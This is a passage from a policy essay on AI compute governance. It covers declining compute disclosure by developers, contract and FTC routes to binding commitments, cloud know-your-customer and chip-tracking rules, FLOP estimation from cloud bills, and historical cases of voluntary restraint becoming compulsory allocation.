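A change of method explains much of the early rise. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked developers to fill in a report. Six developers used the report to publish new information about their compute use. The gains were also uneven. Among the eight developers scored in both years, AI21 Labs and the group behind the StarCoder model each gained 86 percentage points on compute, while OpenAI, Google and Amazon gained nothing.

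The share of contacted companies that agreed to fill in the report then fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research team. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. Another considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

The 2025 edition covered different companies and rewrote most of the 100 items, so the fall from 51 to 26 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison either, although the compute items changed less than many others. The 26 per cent is also an average of widely differing scores. IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, scored 100 per cent on compute and were the only two companies to disclose how much compute their final training run had used. The other eleven companies averaged 12 per cent, and Anthropic,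 OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

Following one fact at one company gives better evidence of a decline. Wan and colleagues list several such cases:

| Company | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and an estimate of energy use | Neither figure |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its compute provider | No provider |
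| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but not the number of chips |

The loss is smaller in Meta's case than in the other two. Meta's figure of 7.38 million chip-hours, at 40 per cent of peak speed, gives about 10^25 FLOP by the hardware method for the models it covers. A company can therefore receive no point for disclosing its training compute but still publish enough information for outsiders to estimate it.

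Developers' own explanations fit the version of the argument in which publishing harms the developer. Google told the researchers that exact FLOP figures, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help people reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 items. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. These are the models that a reporting threshold is meant to catch, so an authority would most want their figures.

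Buyers may also have little interest in compute, since they can try a model and judge it by its answers. Compute is a poor measure of quality, because a developer that gets the same result with less has done better work. Test results are closer to what buyers want to know, and companies' disclosure of them resembles the pattern in the laboratory game. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while reports of risks may invite lawsuits.

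There is some evidence of pressure from business customers. On the compute items, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 58 per cent, against 11 per cent for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues reason that a business that builds on a model takes on its risks and wants assurances. But the group is small, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 11 per cent. Five of the largest developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the overall ranking. Wan and colleagues conclude that such companies want to avoid the bottom but have little to gain from reaching the top.

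### How a cybersecurity guide became a requirement for some

A purchaser that wants information can require it from suppliers instead of waiting until they are embarrassed not to disclose it. The US government, for example, made the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide, mandatory for its own agencies and some of its suppliers. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces how this happened.

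In 2013 an executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write the framework. NIST published it in 2014. It gave organisations a common vocabulary for managing cyber risk under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A statute passed that year confirmed NIST's role and explicitly kept the framework voluntary.

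The next change came in 2016, when the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the questions in federal agencies' annual information security audits under the framework's five functions. This needed no new law or order, because under an existing statute every agency already had an official responsible for its systems and an inspector general who audited them each year. An agency that wanted a good audit now had a reason to organise its work the same way, a year before anyone required it to.

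In 2017 another executive order made agency heads responsible for using the framework. The budget office gave them 90 days to submit a risk assessment describing how they were applying it. The office could then question or cut the technology budget of an agency that had done badly.

The framework then spread beyond government. Federal agencies wrote it into contracts, which made it binding on suppliers that wanted the work. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a recognised standard, such as the framework.

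These state laws leave a company free to ignore the framework, but they make ignoring it more expensive. Suppose that following the framework would cost a company an extra $300,000 a year, and that each year the company faces a 2 per cent chance of a $20 million lawsuit that the defence would defeat. The protection is then worth 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year, so the company does better by adopting the framework. The calculation is the same as for a legislative threat, except that the risk is a lawsuit rather than a new law.

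| Who | What ties them to the framework | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms in general | NIST's invitation | 1 |
| Firms that want the states' protection from lawsuits | A condition of the legal defence | 3 |
| Suppliers with the relevant contract terms | The contract | 3 |
| Federal agencies since 2017 | An executive order, backed by budget reviews | 4 |

The scale is designed for firms, so it applies to agencies only by analogy. A president could also revoke the order with a signature. Most private firms are still in the first row. Liu stresses that the framework as a whole remains voluntary even for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. After more than a decade, it is compulsory only for organisations that the government controls or pays.

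Liu also argues that private firms adopted the framework as their default because federal audits and budgets were organized around it. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes, since a free, widely understood guide might have spread even among firms that never sold to the government. Liu contrasts the framework with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code that never became law. The government had no contracts or budgets through which to press consumer technology companies to comply with that code.

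### Federal contracts for AI

The federal government is a major buyer of AI, and Liu expects it could use its purchasing power in the same way. It has already used contracts to influence AI models, though for a different purpose. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language models. Suppliers could meet part of the requirement by disclosing a model's evaluations or its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers.

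Like other contract conditions, these terms are at step 3. They show that a contract can make some disclosure compulsory without requiring compute reporting, since a supplier could meet them without revealing how many FLOP it had used.

Contracts could also make a voluntary scheme more binding. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit unreleased models for government review and rules out mandatory licensing. If agencies bought only models that had gone through this review, the review would move to step 3 for developers that wanted federal business.

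The cybersecurity route would be harder to copy for AI because developers train and test their models outside government. Inspectors general already had the power to audit their own agencies' systems, but an agency can check an AI developer's work only as far as the contract allows. Developers with large private markets can also afford to refuse intrusive terms, especially if the federal contract is small. The government therefore has the most leverage over companies that depend on its business, and these may not be the ones with the largest training runs.

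### When breaking a promise is deception

A public promise can also expose a developer to a charge of deception. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

Suppose a developer promises to publish safety tests before every release and then releases a model without them. The FTC could easily show that the tests were missing, but it would have more trouble showing that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom may never have heard of it. The case would be stronger if the developer had advertised the promise, or if business customers had asked about it before they bought.

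A successful case can turn a promise into a legal duty for one company. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order that governed its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. The order did not bind competitors that had made similar promises.

So far, a developer that falls short of a promise about AI has had more to fear from politicians. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Google was late in publishing the technical report and model card (a document that describes a model and its tests) for Gemini 2.5. The delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments.

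Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. Because they made their commitments in public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish those that break them, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But Cato points out that the text does not settle who decides whether a company's internal controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action. The accord also does not bind new developers that never signed it. Courts might eventually treat it as the standard for the whole industry, but Cato expects that to take time.

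The wording of a promise matters because the FTC has to show that the company misled people. That is easier with a specific promise, such as "We will publish our training compute within 30 days of release," than with a promise of "robust" controls, which leaves the company much more room to argue. The risk of an FTC case therefore gives company lawyers a reason to keep future promises vague, so an authority that punishes broken pledges may get fewer precise compute figures in later voluntary pledges.

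An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry is evidence that the FTC believes it has authority over AI developers. It does not establish that any of them broke a promise, because an investigation comes before any formal complaint. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that harm consumers, even if the company promised nothing. The inquiry alone leaves safety pledges at step 2, but a complaint that cited a broken pledge would be much stronger evidence that such pledges are binding.

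## Measuring systems that are put to new uses

Buyers and regulators can demand only figures that a company can produce. When a company already takes a measurement for its own purposes, a reporting law only has to require a copy. If nobody measures the activity, the law has to make companies install new equipment, and opponents can argue that the equipment doesn't work or costs too much.

In the earlier example of legislative threat, a reporting law would have cost a developer 20 million dollars. Suppose 15 million of this was for a system to measure its computing use, and the developer later builds one anyway to control its spending. The law would now cost it only 5 million more. If the law still has a 0.25 chance of passing, the developer will spend at most 1.25 million on voluntary measures to avoid it, down from 5 million. It also has less reason to lobby against the law, which may make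 the law more likely to pass.

### What counts as function creep

Once a measurement exists, other authorities can use it with little extra effort. This can lead to function creep, which Koops defines as a contestable change in a system's proper activity. The term is a criticism, but he considers it useful in debates because it requires an argument about whether the change is right.

A cloud company's log of chip-hours could change in several ways:

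- **New purpose.** A ministry that collected the log to plan the electricity grid starts using it to look for unreported AI models.
- **New users of the data.** The ministry gives the police access to the log.
- **New people covered.** The log at first covers only foreign customers, and the ministry extends it to domestic ones.

These need different safeguards, because a ban on sharing the log with the police would not stop the ministry itself from using it for a new purpose.

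### India's Aadhaar number

In 2010, India began issuing Aadhaar numbers, 12-digit numbers that are each linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government presented enrolment as voluntary. It wanted to help people without papers prove their identity, and to stop others from claiming welfare in their names.

By 2017 it was hard to live in India without an Aadhaar number. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 let the government make the number a condition of subsidies and benefits, and let private companies use it to identify customers. The next year Parliament required taxpayers to quote it on their returns, the finance ministry required people to link it to their bank accounts, and the telecoms department told phone companies to check all their subscribers against it. The number now had new purposes, such as registering phones, and new users, such as banks. It also covered people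 who had never claimed a benefit, because taxpayers had to enrol.

Each extension was cheap because the government had already paid to enroll more than a billion people and to set up a service that confirmed whether a fingerprint matched a number. A bank that wanted to check a customer needed a fingerprint reader and a connection to this service.

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the scheme in court in 2012, and other petitioners followed. Some feared that the state could trace people's lives through their identity checks. Welfare campaigners reported that ration shops were turning away people whose fingerprints did not scan. The Supreme Court ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking a number, but the government kept adding requirements while the case continued.

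On 26 September 2018 the court upheld most of the Act by four votes to one. The government could still require the Aadhaar number for welfare benefits and tax returns, which are steps 3 and 4 on the scale of compulsion when applied to individuals. The court struck down the requirements for bank accounts and phones, and the provision that let companies demand the number by contract. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer chose to. The judgment reversed some of the new uses but left in place the register that had made them easy to introduce.

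### Driving-hours recorders in American lorries

American lorry drivers have had to limit and record their working hours since the 1930s. They used paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. In 1988 federal regulators allowed fleets to use automatic recorders instead. The duty to keep a record was already at step 4, but the automatic recorders were optional.

It took another 29 years for the recorders to become compulsory. Regulators proposed a mandate in 2000 but dropped it in 2003, citing a lack of industry support and of data on safety and costs. In 2010 they issued a narrower rule for companies that had often broken the limits on drivers' hours. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2011 because the regulators had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. Congress ordered a general mandate in 2012. The mandate took effect in December 2017 and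 reached step 5 in April 2018, when inspectors began to order drivers without a recorder off the road.

The mandate was fairly cheap because many large fleets already tracked their lorries electronically, and modern engines supply speed and distance data through a standard socket. Fleets could keep their older recorders for two more years. Vehicles with pre-2000 engines are exempt, largely because many of those engines cannot supply the data.

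The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their lorries, fought the mandate in court. It objected to constant surveillance and argued that companies would use the records to pressure tired drivers to keep driving. The American Trucking Associations, in which large fleets are influential, supported the mandate. Many of its members already had recorders, so the mandate would mostly raise costs for their smaller competitors.

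Congress limited the new uses in advance. The transport department may use the data only to enforce safety rules, and the devices record location less precisely when a driver uses the lorry for personal travel. These limits don't stop lawyers in crash cases from asking for the records. But the government's purpose and the drivers covered stayed largely the same as under the paper system, so this was hardening with little function creep.

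### What cloud companies already record

Cloud companies are in a similar position to the large fleets before 2017. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that they collect data for billing, marketing, improving their services and meeting legal obligations, and that much of it could also serve to verify customers' identities and activities. The main records are these:

| Record | Why the company keeps it | What it cannot show |
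|---|---|---|
| Account name, payment details, login addresses | Billing and fraud checks | Who ultimately owns or directs the customer |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Billing | How hard the chips worked, or on which model |
| Power draw, temperature and faults | Maintenance | What the calculations were for |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Billing and detecting attacks | What encrypted data contained |

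*Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that a provider could probably use such records to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate its size. The records would not show what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, and the provider would need access to the customer's code and data to find out. With further research, "confidential computing", which keeps data protected while a chip processes it, might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. The paper also lists evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer might disguise a training run as other work.

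### From a bill to a FLOP total

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests defining a threshold by total operations because providers can calculate these from the chip-hours on a customer's bill. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that the customer achieves 40 per cent of it. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

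10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The bill would show 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, each is worth 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. Every input is uncertain, however:

| Input | Source of uncertainty | Example | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Some may be spares | 9,000 working | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| | The customer may rent more from another company | 15,000 in all | 4.7 × 10^25 |
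| 10^15 FLOP per second | Many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers | 2 × 10^15 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 40 per cent utilisation | A bill doesn't record it | 30 to 50 per cent | 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | Part of the time may go on experiments or failed runs | 60 days of training | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The total is 1.4 × 10^25 if all the low values are true and 1.2 × 10^26, more than eight times as much, if all the high values are. The whole range lies above the European threshold of 10^25, so this bill would justify asking the customer about its model, but it would not show whether the model had passed 10^26. The provider could narrow the range with its own maintenance data, which give some idea of how hard the chips worked, but only the customer can say how much of the time went into the finished model.

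### Customer checks for cloud companies

The American plan for identity checks on cloud customers gained a new purpose before any company had to carry out the checks. The plan began with an executive order of January 2021 on foreigners who used American cloud services for cyberattacks, and the AI order of October 2023 extended it to the training of AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department's draft rule of 29 January 2024 implemented parts of both orders.

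According to the law firm Blank Rome, the draft would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report any foreigners they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also let the department restrict certain foreigners' access to cloud services. Lawyers for technology companies objected to the draft's breadth. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, called the duties potentially burdensome and noted that they would extend to services such as domain-name lookup, which have little to do with training AI.

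The draft rule never became compulsory, as no final version appears to have been issued. The AI order behind part of it was revoked in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025.

The department later introduced customer checks through export law instead. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

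Under the rule, a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The seller is expected to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) stresses that if a data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

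The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. A data centre can check this from its own records by multiplying the number of chips it rents out by their rating. At 16 bits, the limit equals about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A customer with that much capacity would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, so the rule covers customers far smaller than the developers of the largest models.

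This is hardening for chip sellers, because in May 2025 BIS had only issued guidance suggesting that exporters look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, and the new rule puts sellers at step 4. Foreign data centres are also at step 4 if they can't do business without advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that they can come under the rule even after buying the chips, because a new use of installed chips can require permission. Those already providing more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

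However, the rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, and the 2024 draft would have covered only foreign customers. Neither would have applied to an American developer renting chips in Texas. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed adding domestic customers who use enough computing to train the most advanced models.

The rule may also change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and its legal authority is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it more authority. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. BIS now maintains that an existing export rule has restricted some remote access since 2023. Morrison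 Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

### From optional software to a chip-tracking law

Customer checks don't show whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. One way to find out is to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The test doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely would pass.

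In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install. It was mainly for data-centre operators to track power use, temperature and faults, but it could also help to establish a chip's location. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that "neocloud" customers (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States would have to adopt software of this type, called Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The requirement is at step 3 because it binds only companies that want Nvidia's chips, though many would find it hard to do without them.

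Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would legally require such checks, in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsors the bill and said that they never put this in writing, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's decision to require tracking software of its own customers supports it.

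The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March by 42 votes to 0, shortly after prosecutors charged three people with smuggling AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that manufacturers would also have to pass on credible information about diverted chips. The committee's version was fairly mild. It did not require location technology or a remote off-switch, it accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms, and it let the Commerce Department waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

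Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised that version from the other side. She says she has no legal expertise, but she quotes the bill's text. The bill lets the department choose "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to hide the evidence. It also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If that wording survives, the tools Nvidia has already built will help determine how much the department can demand. A company that develops tracking software to show that no law is needed may therefore make a stricter law possible.

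Support grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Unnamed people quoted by Eastland said that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act, and that the text had changed little.

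The bill is not yet law, so chip tracking remains at step 3. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, which makes a legal duty likely. Nvidia made its announcement three days before the senator's decision, too late to prevent the bill if that was the aim.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the replies

Cloud customers may not want a government to know what they are working on, and even their total compute use can be a trade secret. A competitor who saw a sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours could infer that a new model is coming. Foreign customers may also leave American cloud companies if they think the US government can inspect their records, a risk that *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges.

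One response is aggregation, or reporting and publishing only combined figures. A ministry can plan electricity supply using a regional total, without customers' names. But a total doesn't hide individual figures if there are few large customers. If two developers use nearly all the chips in a region, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Aggregation is also useless for finding a particular training run, because the authority has to know who is responsible for it.

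Confidentiality law can protect figures that have to identify a customer. In the United States, it is a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. This protects a developer against leaks to competitors, but an agency could still use the figures for a new purpose. The law on lorry recorders addresses that risk by limiting what the transport department may do with the data. The November chip rule requires data centres to give information about their customer checks to the companies that sell them chips, and secrecy rules for officials don't bind those companies. A seller could learn about its customers' business, and only a contract might stop it from using what it learns.

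Supporters of customer checks also propose narrow thresholds. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 14 million dollars at an assumed two dollars an hour. A student who rents eight chips for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of that. The *Know-Your-Customer Scheme* paper adds that a provider already has its customers' usage figures, so limiting access to computing need not involve collecting more private data. This is a good answer to fears about collection, but it doesn't address what happens to the figures once the government has them.

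A threshold that covers few developers at first may later cover more. The paper recommends that the government review the threshold regularly as training methods and society change. But an agency that can raise it to spare ordinary developers can usually also lower it, which would bring in people the original scheme left out.

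## Shortages, emergencies and compulsory allocation

A measuring system shows an authority how much of a resource each user consumes. In a shortage, the authority may also want to decide who gets the resource. Governments normally leave that to prices, but in an emergency they often hold prices down and ask users to take less. In three American cases, involving wartime metals, imported oil and petroleum products, the government replaced its request with an order within two years.

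### Why restraint unravels

Suppose ten users share a supply of 100 units a month at a fixed price. Each wants 12, or 120 in total, but the government asks each to take only 10. The supplier fills orders as they arrive. Anyone who orders 12 early gets 12, and the users who comply with the request share what is left equally.

| Users who take 12 | Left for the others | Each of the others gets | What one of them would gain by taking 12 |
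|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 76 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 52 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 28 | 7 | 5 |

The first user to ignore the request gains 2 units and leaves each of the other nine with about 0.2 less, which they may not notice. As more users do the same, the gain from taking more rises, and so does the temptation. In the earlier example of five AI developers, by contrast, the gain from publishing shrank with each step. If nine users each try to take 12 units, they want 108 in total, so even they fall short and the tenth gets nothing.

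Users who expect this also order more than they need. If all ten order 15 in the hope of getting 12, orders exceed supply by 50 units when the real gap is 20. An authority that relies on stated needs will misjudge the shortage and reward the users who exaggerate most.

Restraint can last where users are few, can see what the others take and can punish cheats. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes irrigation and fishing communities that managed this for generations. Paying people to hold back can also work, because anyone who takes more loses the payment. Otherwise the authority needs a penalty. Suppose a user allotted 10 units a month takes 12 and, if caught, loses the next month's 10. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one in five, because the expected loss is then greater than the 2 extra units. But the authority can detect cheating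 only if it knows how much each user took.

### Metals in the Second World War

The United States first rationed metals by giving military orders priority ratings, and suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. Soon the top-rated orders alone called for more material than was available. In January 1942 the new War Production Board, which ran the war economy, found that the military's plans for the year came to about $60 billion, while industry could produce an estimated $40 billion. The Bureau of the Budget's official history, *Full Tide of War*, describes scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, that closed briefly during the summer and autumn because materials had stopped arriving.

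The government had been trying out an alternative, the Production Requirements Plan, since December 1941. Each firm that joined submitted a single statement of all the materials it needed. Officials compared the total with the supply, then authorised how much each plant could buy based on its production schedule, past use and stocks. After the summer's stoppages, the plan became compulsory for some 10,000 larger war contractors, from October 1942 according to the official history. Some firms may have had to take part earlier, because the War Production Board had issued a regulation on the plan by June, *Priorities regulations. Priorities regulation 11, as amended June 22, 1942* (1942).

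Officials needed the figures on stocks because they could not work out a plant's shortfall from its stated need alone. Suppose the board has 70 tons of steel to share between two plants, each of which needs 60 tons this quarter. One has 50 tons in its yard and the other has none. If the board knows only their needs, it gives each 35 tons. The first plant then has 25 tons more than it needs, and the second has to stop a little over halfway through its work. If the board also knows their stocks, it gives the first plant 10 tons and the second 60, and both can finish their work.

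But the first plant loses 25 tons by reporting honestly, and its managers would like to keep them in case the next quarter is worse. If reporting were voluntary, the plants with the most spare steel would have the most reason not to report. This is why allocation required compulsory reporting. The reports under the plan revealed large excess stocks. Officials found shipyards holding steel that they could not use for 18 months, at a time when the navy urgently needed ships to fight submarines. By June 1943, industry had to file reports of inventories and shipments, according to a list of forms in the War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943).

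The War Production Board could enforce its rules without going to court. Under an order it issued on 31 December 1942, it could bar an offender from receiving, processing or using any material under priority control (War Production Board, 1942), a penalty manufacturers had more reason to fear than most fines.

Some large industrialists and the army's supply branch called the Production Requirements Plan unworkable because officials in Washington had to deal with every plant separately. The board announced its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, on 2 November 1942. The new plan came partly into effect on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July. Under it, the board divided only steel, copper and aluminium among government agencies, of which there were twelve according to the official history and fourteen according to *interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943),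 an article from the US Naval Institute. Each agency passed shares to its main contractors, and they passed shares to their subcontractors. The board therefore had far fewer recipients, but firms still had to report their needs up the same chain.

The official history describes the wartime controls as a great success. It also stresses that no method of allocation could have met the original targets, because their total was too large. The army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, which was about what industry delivered.

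A scheme for parts such as valves and motors became compulsory even faster. The board launched the Component Scheduling Plan on 1 June 1943 as a voluntary way for contractors to tell their suppliers which ship or tank each part was for and when they needed it. It made the forms compulsory on 17 September. In February 1944, while the war was still going on, the board loosened the scheme because the paperwork had proved unworkable. It simplified the procedure and dropped the separate category for these parts.

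### Oil imports, 1957 to 1973

In the 1950s, American oil producers were losing sales to cheaper imports. The Eisenhower administration feared that the country would come to depend on foreign oil that an enemy could cut off, and the closure of the Suez Canal in 1956 made that danger easier to imagine. In July 1957 the administration asked companies to limit their crude oil imports east of the Rocky Mountains. It asked established importers to cut theirs to 10 per cent below their average for 1954 to 1956.

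This made the right to import scarce, and importers faced the same temptation as the ten users. If one company gave up a barrel, a competitor could sell a cheap foreign barrel in its place. A few companies refused to cut, newcomers demanded a share, and importers could bring in partly refined oil, which the limits did not cover.

The government first used its own purchasing power. Executive Order 10761, of March 1958, restricted federal oil purchases to suppliers that complied with the voluntary limits, which put the scheme at step 3 on the scale of compulsion for companies that wanted government business. This was not enough, and in February 1959 the government's civil defence agency found that imports threatened national security, a finding that gave the president legal power to restrict them. On 10 March, President Eisenhower issued Proclamation 3279, which banned imports of crude oil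 and the main petroleum products without a licence. This moved the scheme to step 4, about twenty months after the first request.

The quotas lasted 14 years. A cabinet task force estimated in 1970 that they had cost American consumers about $5 billion the previous year. By then American oil production was near its peak and demand was still growing, so limits on foreign oil made less and less sense. In this case the approaching shortage helped to end the compulsory quotas, which President Nixon replaced with import fees in the spring of 1973.

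### Petroleum products, 1973 to 1981

The same shortage soon led to compulsory rules inside the country. Federal controls had held fuel prices down since August 1971, which encouraged people to buy more fuel and gave companies less reason to supply it. By spring 1973, large oil companies were supplying their own filling stations first, and independent stations and some farmers could not get enough fuel.

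In April, Congress gave the president power to allocate petroleum products, but in May the administration began with a voluntary scheme. The administration asked each supplier to give every customer the same share of its output as the customer had received from October 1971 to September 1972. Taking part meant sending scarce fuel to independent stations that competed with the company's own, and companies faced no penalty for refusing.

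The government then introduced compulsory rules product by product. In October it imposed them for propane and announced them for heating oil, diesel and similar fuels from 1 November. Arab oil producers also began their embargo in October, after war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. On 27 November President Nixon signed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which gave him 15 days to issue rules on the price and distribution of crude oil and all the main refined products. The embargo sped up the law but wasn't its only cause, since the Senate had passed a version in June.

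The rules covered oil from the well to the filling station, but they allocated fuel according to where people had bought it in the base period. Drivers who feared a shortage were now travelling less and filling up closer to home. In 1974 and again in 1979, motorists in some cities queued for hours while other areas had fuel to spare. President Carter began to lift price controls on crude oil in 1979. President Reagan ended the remaining price and allocation controls on 28 January 1981 with Executive Order 12287, and the Act expired that September.

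### Higgs's ratchet

All three sets of controls ended, but the government did not give up everything it had gained. The economic historian Robert Higgs offered a general account of this in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). His thesis is usually called the ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns easily in one direction only. It can be set out in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the public and organised interests demand that the government act.
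2. Officials prefer orders to taxes, because a tax shows people what a policy costs and an order hides much of the cost.
3. The orders create agencies, legal precedents and groups that profit from them, and these outlast the crisis.
4. People who have lived under controls find them less objectionable, so opposition to the next set is weaker.
5. After the crisis, the government's power therefore shrinks, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis, and the next emergency starts from there.

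Higgs is concerned with how much governments may decide. Public spending is a poor measure of this, because ordering a factory to send its steel to a particular buyer may cost the treasury almost nothing.

Shortages created a clear demand for action in 1942, when factories lacked materials, and in 1973, when drivers lacked fuel. A serious AI incident could create a similar demand without a shortage. The oil quotas fit this pattern less well, because the pressure for them came mainly from domestic oil and coal producers, and most consumers would have been better off with cheap imports.

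The quotas, however, are the best example of hidden cost. Consumers paid the $5 billion through higher prices, and none of it appeared in the federal budget as spending. The war is a weaker example because, although metal allocation kept prices down, Congress also raised taxes openly and extended the income tax to most workers.

Higgs's claim about what outlasts a crisis can be checked against the three cases:

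| Case | What ended | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Metals | The War Production Board, in November 1945, and the allotments of steel, copper and aluminium | Experience with allocation, which the government used again in the Korean War, and later a standing power to put defence orders first |
| Oil imports | The quotas, in 1973 | The president's power to restrict imports on grounds of national security |
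| Petroleum products | Price and allocation controls, in 1981 | The Department of Energy, the emergency oil reserve, and compulsory energy surveys |

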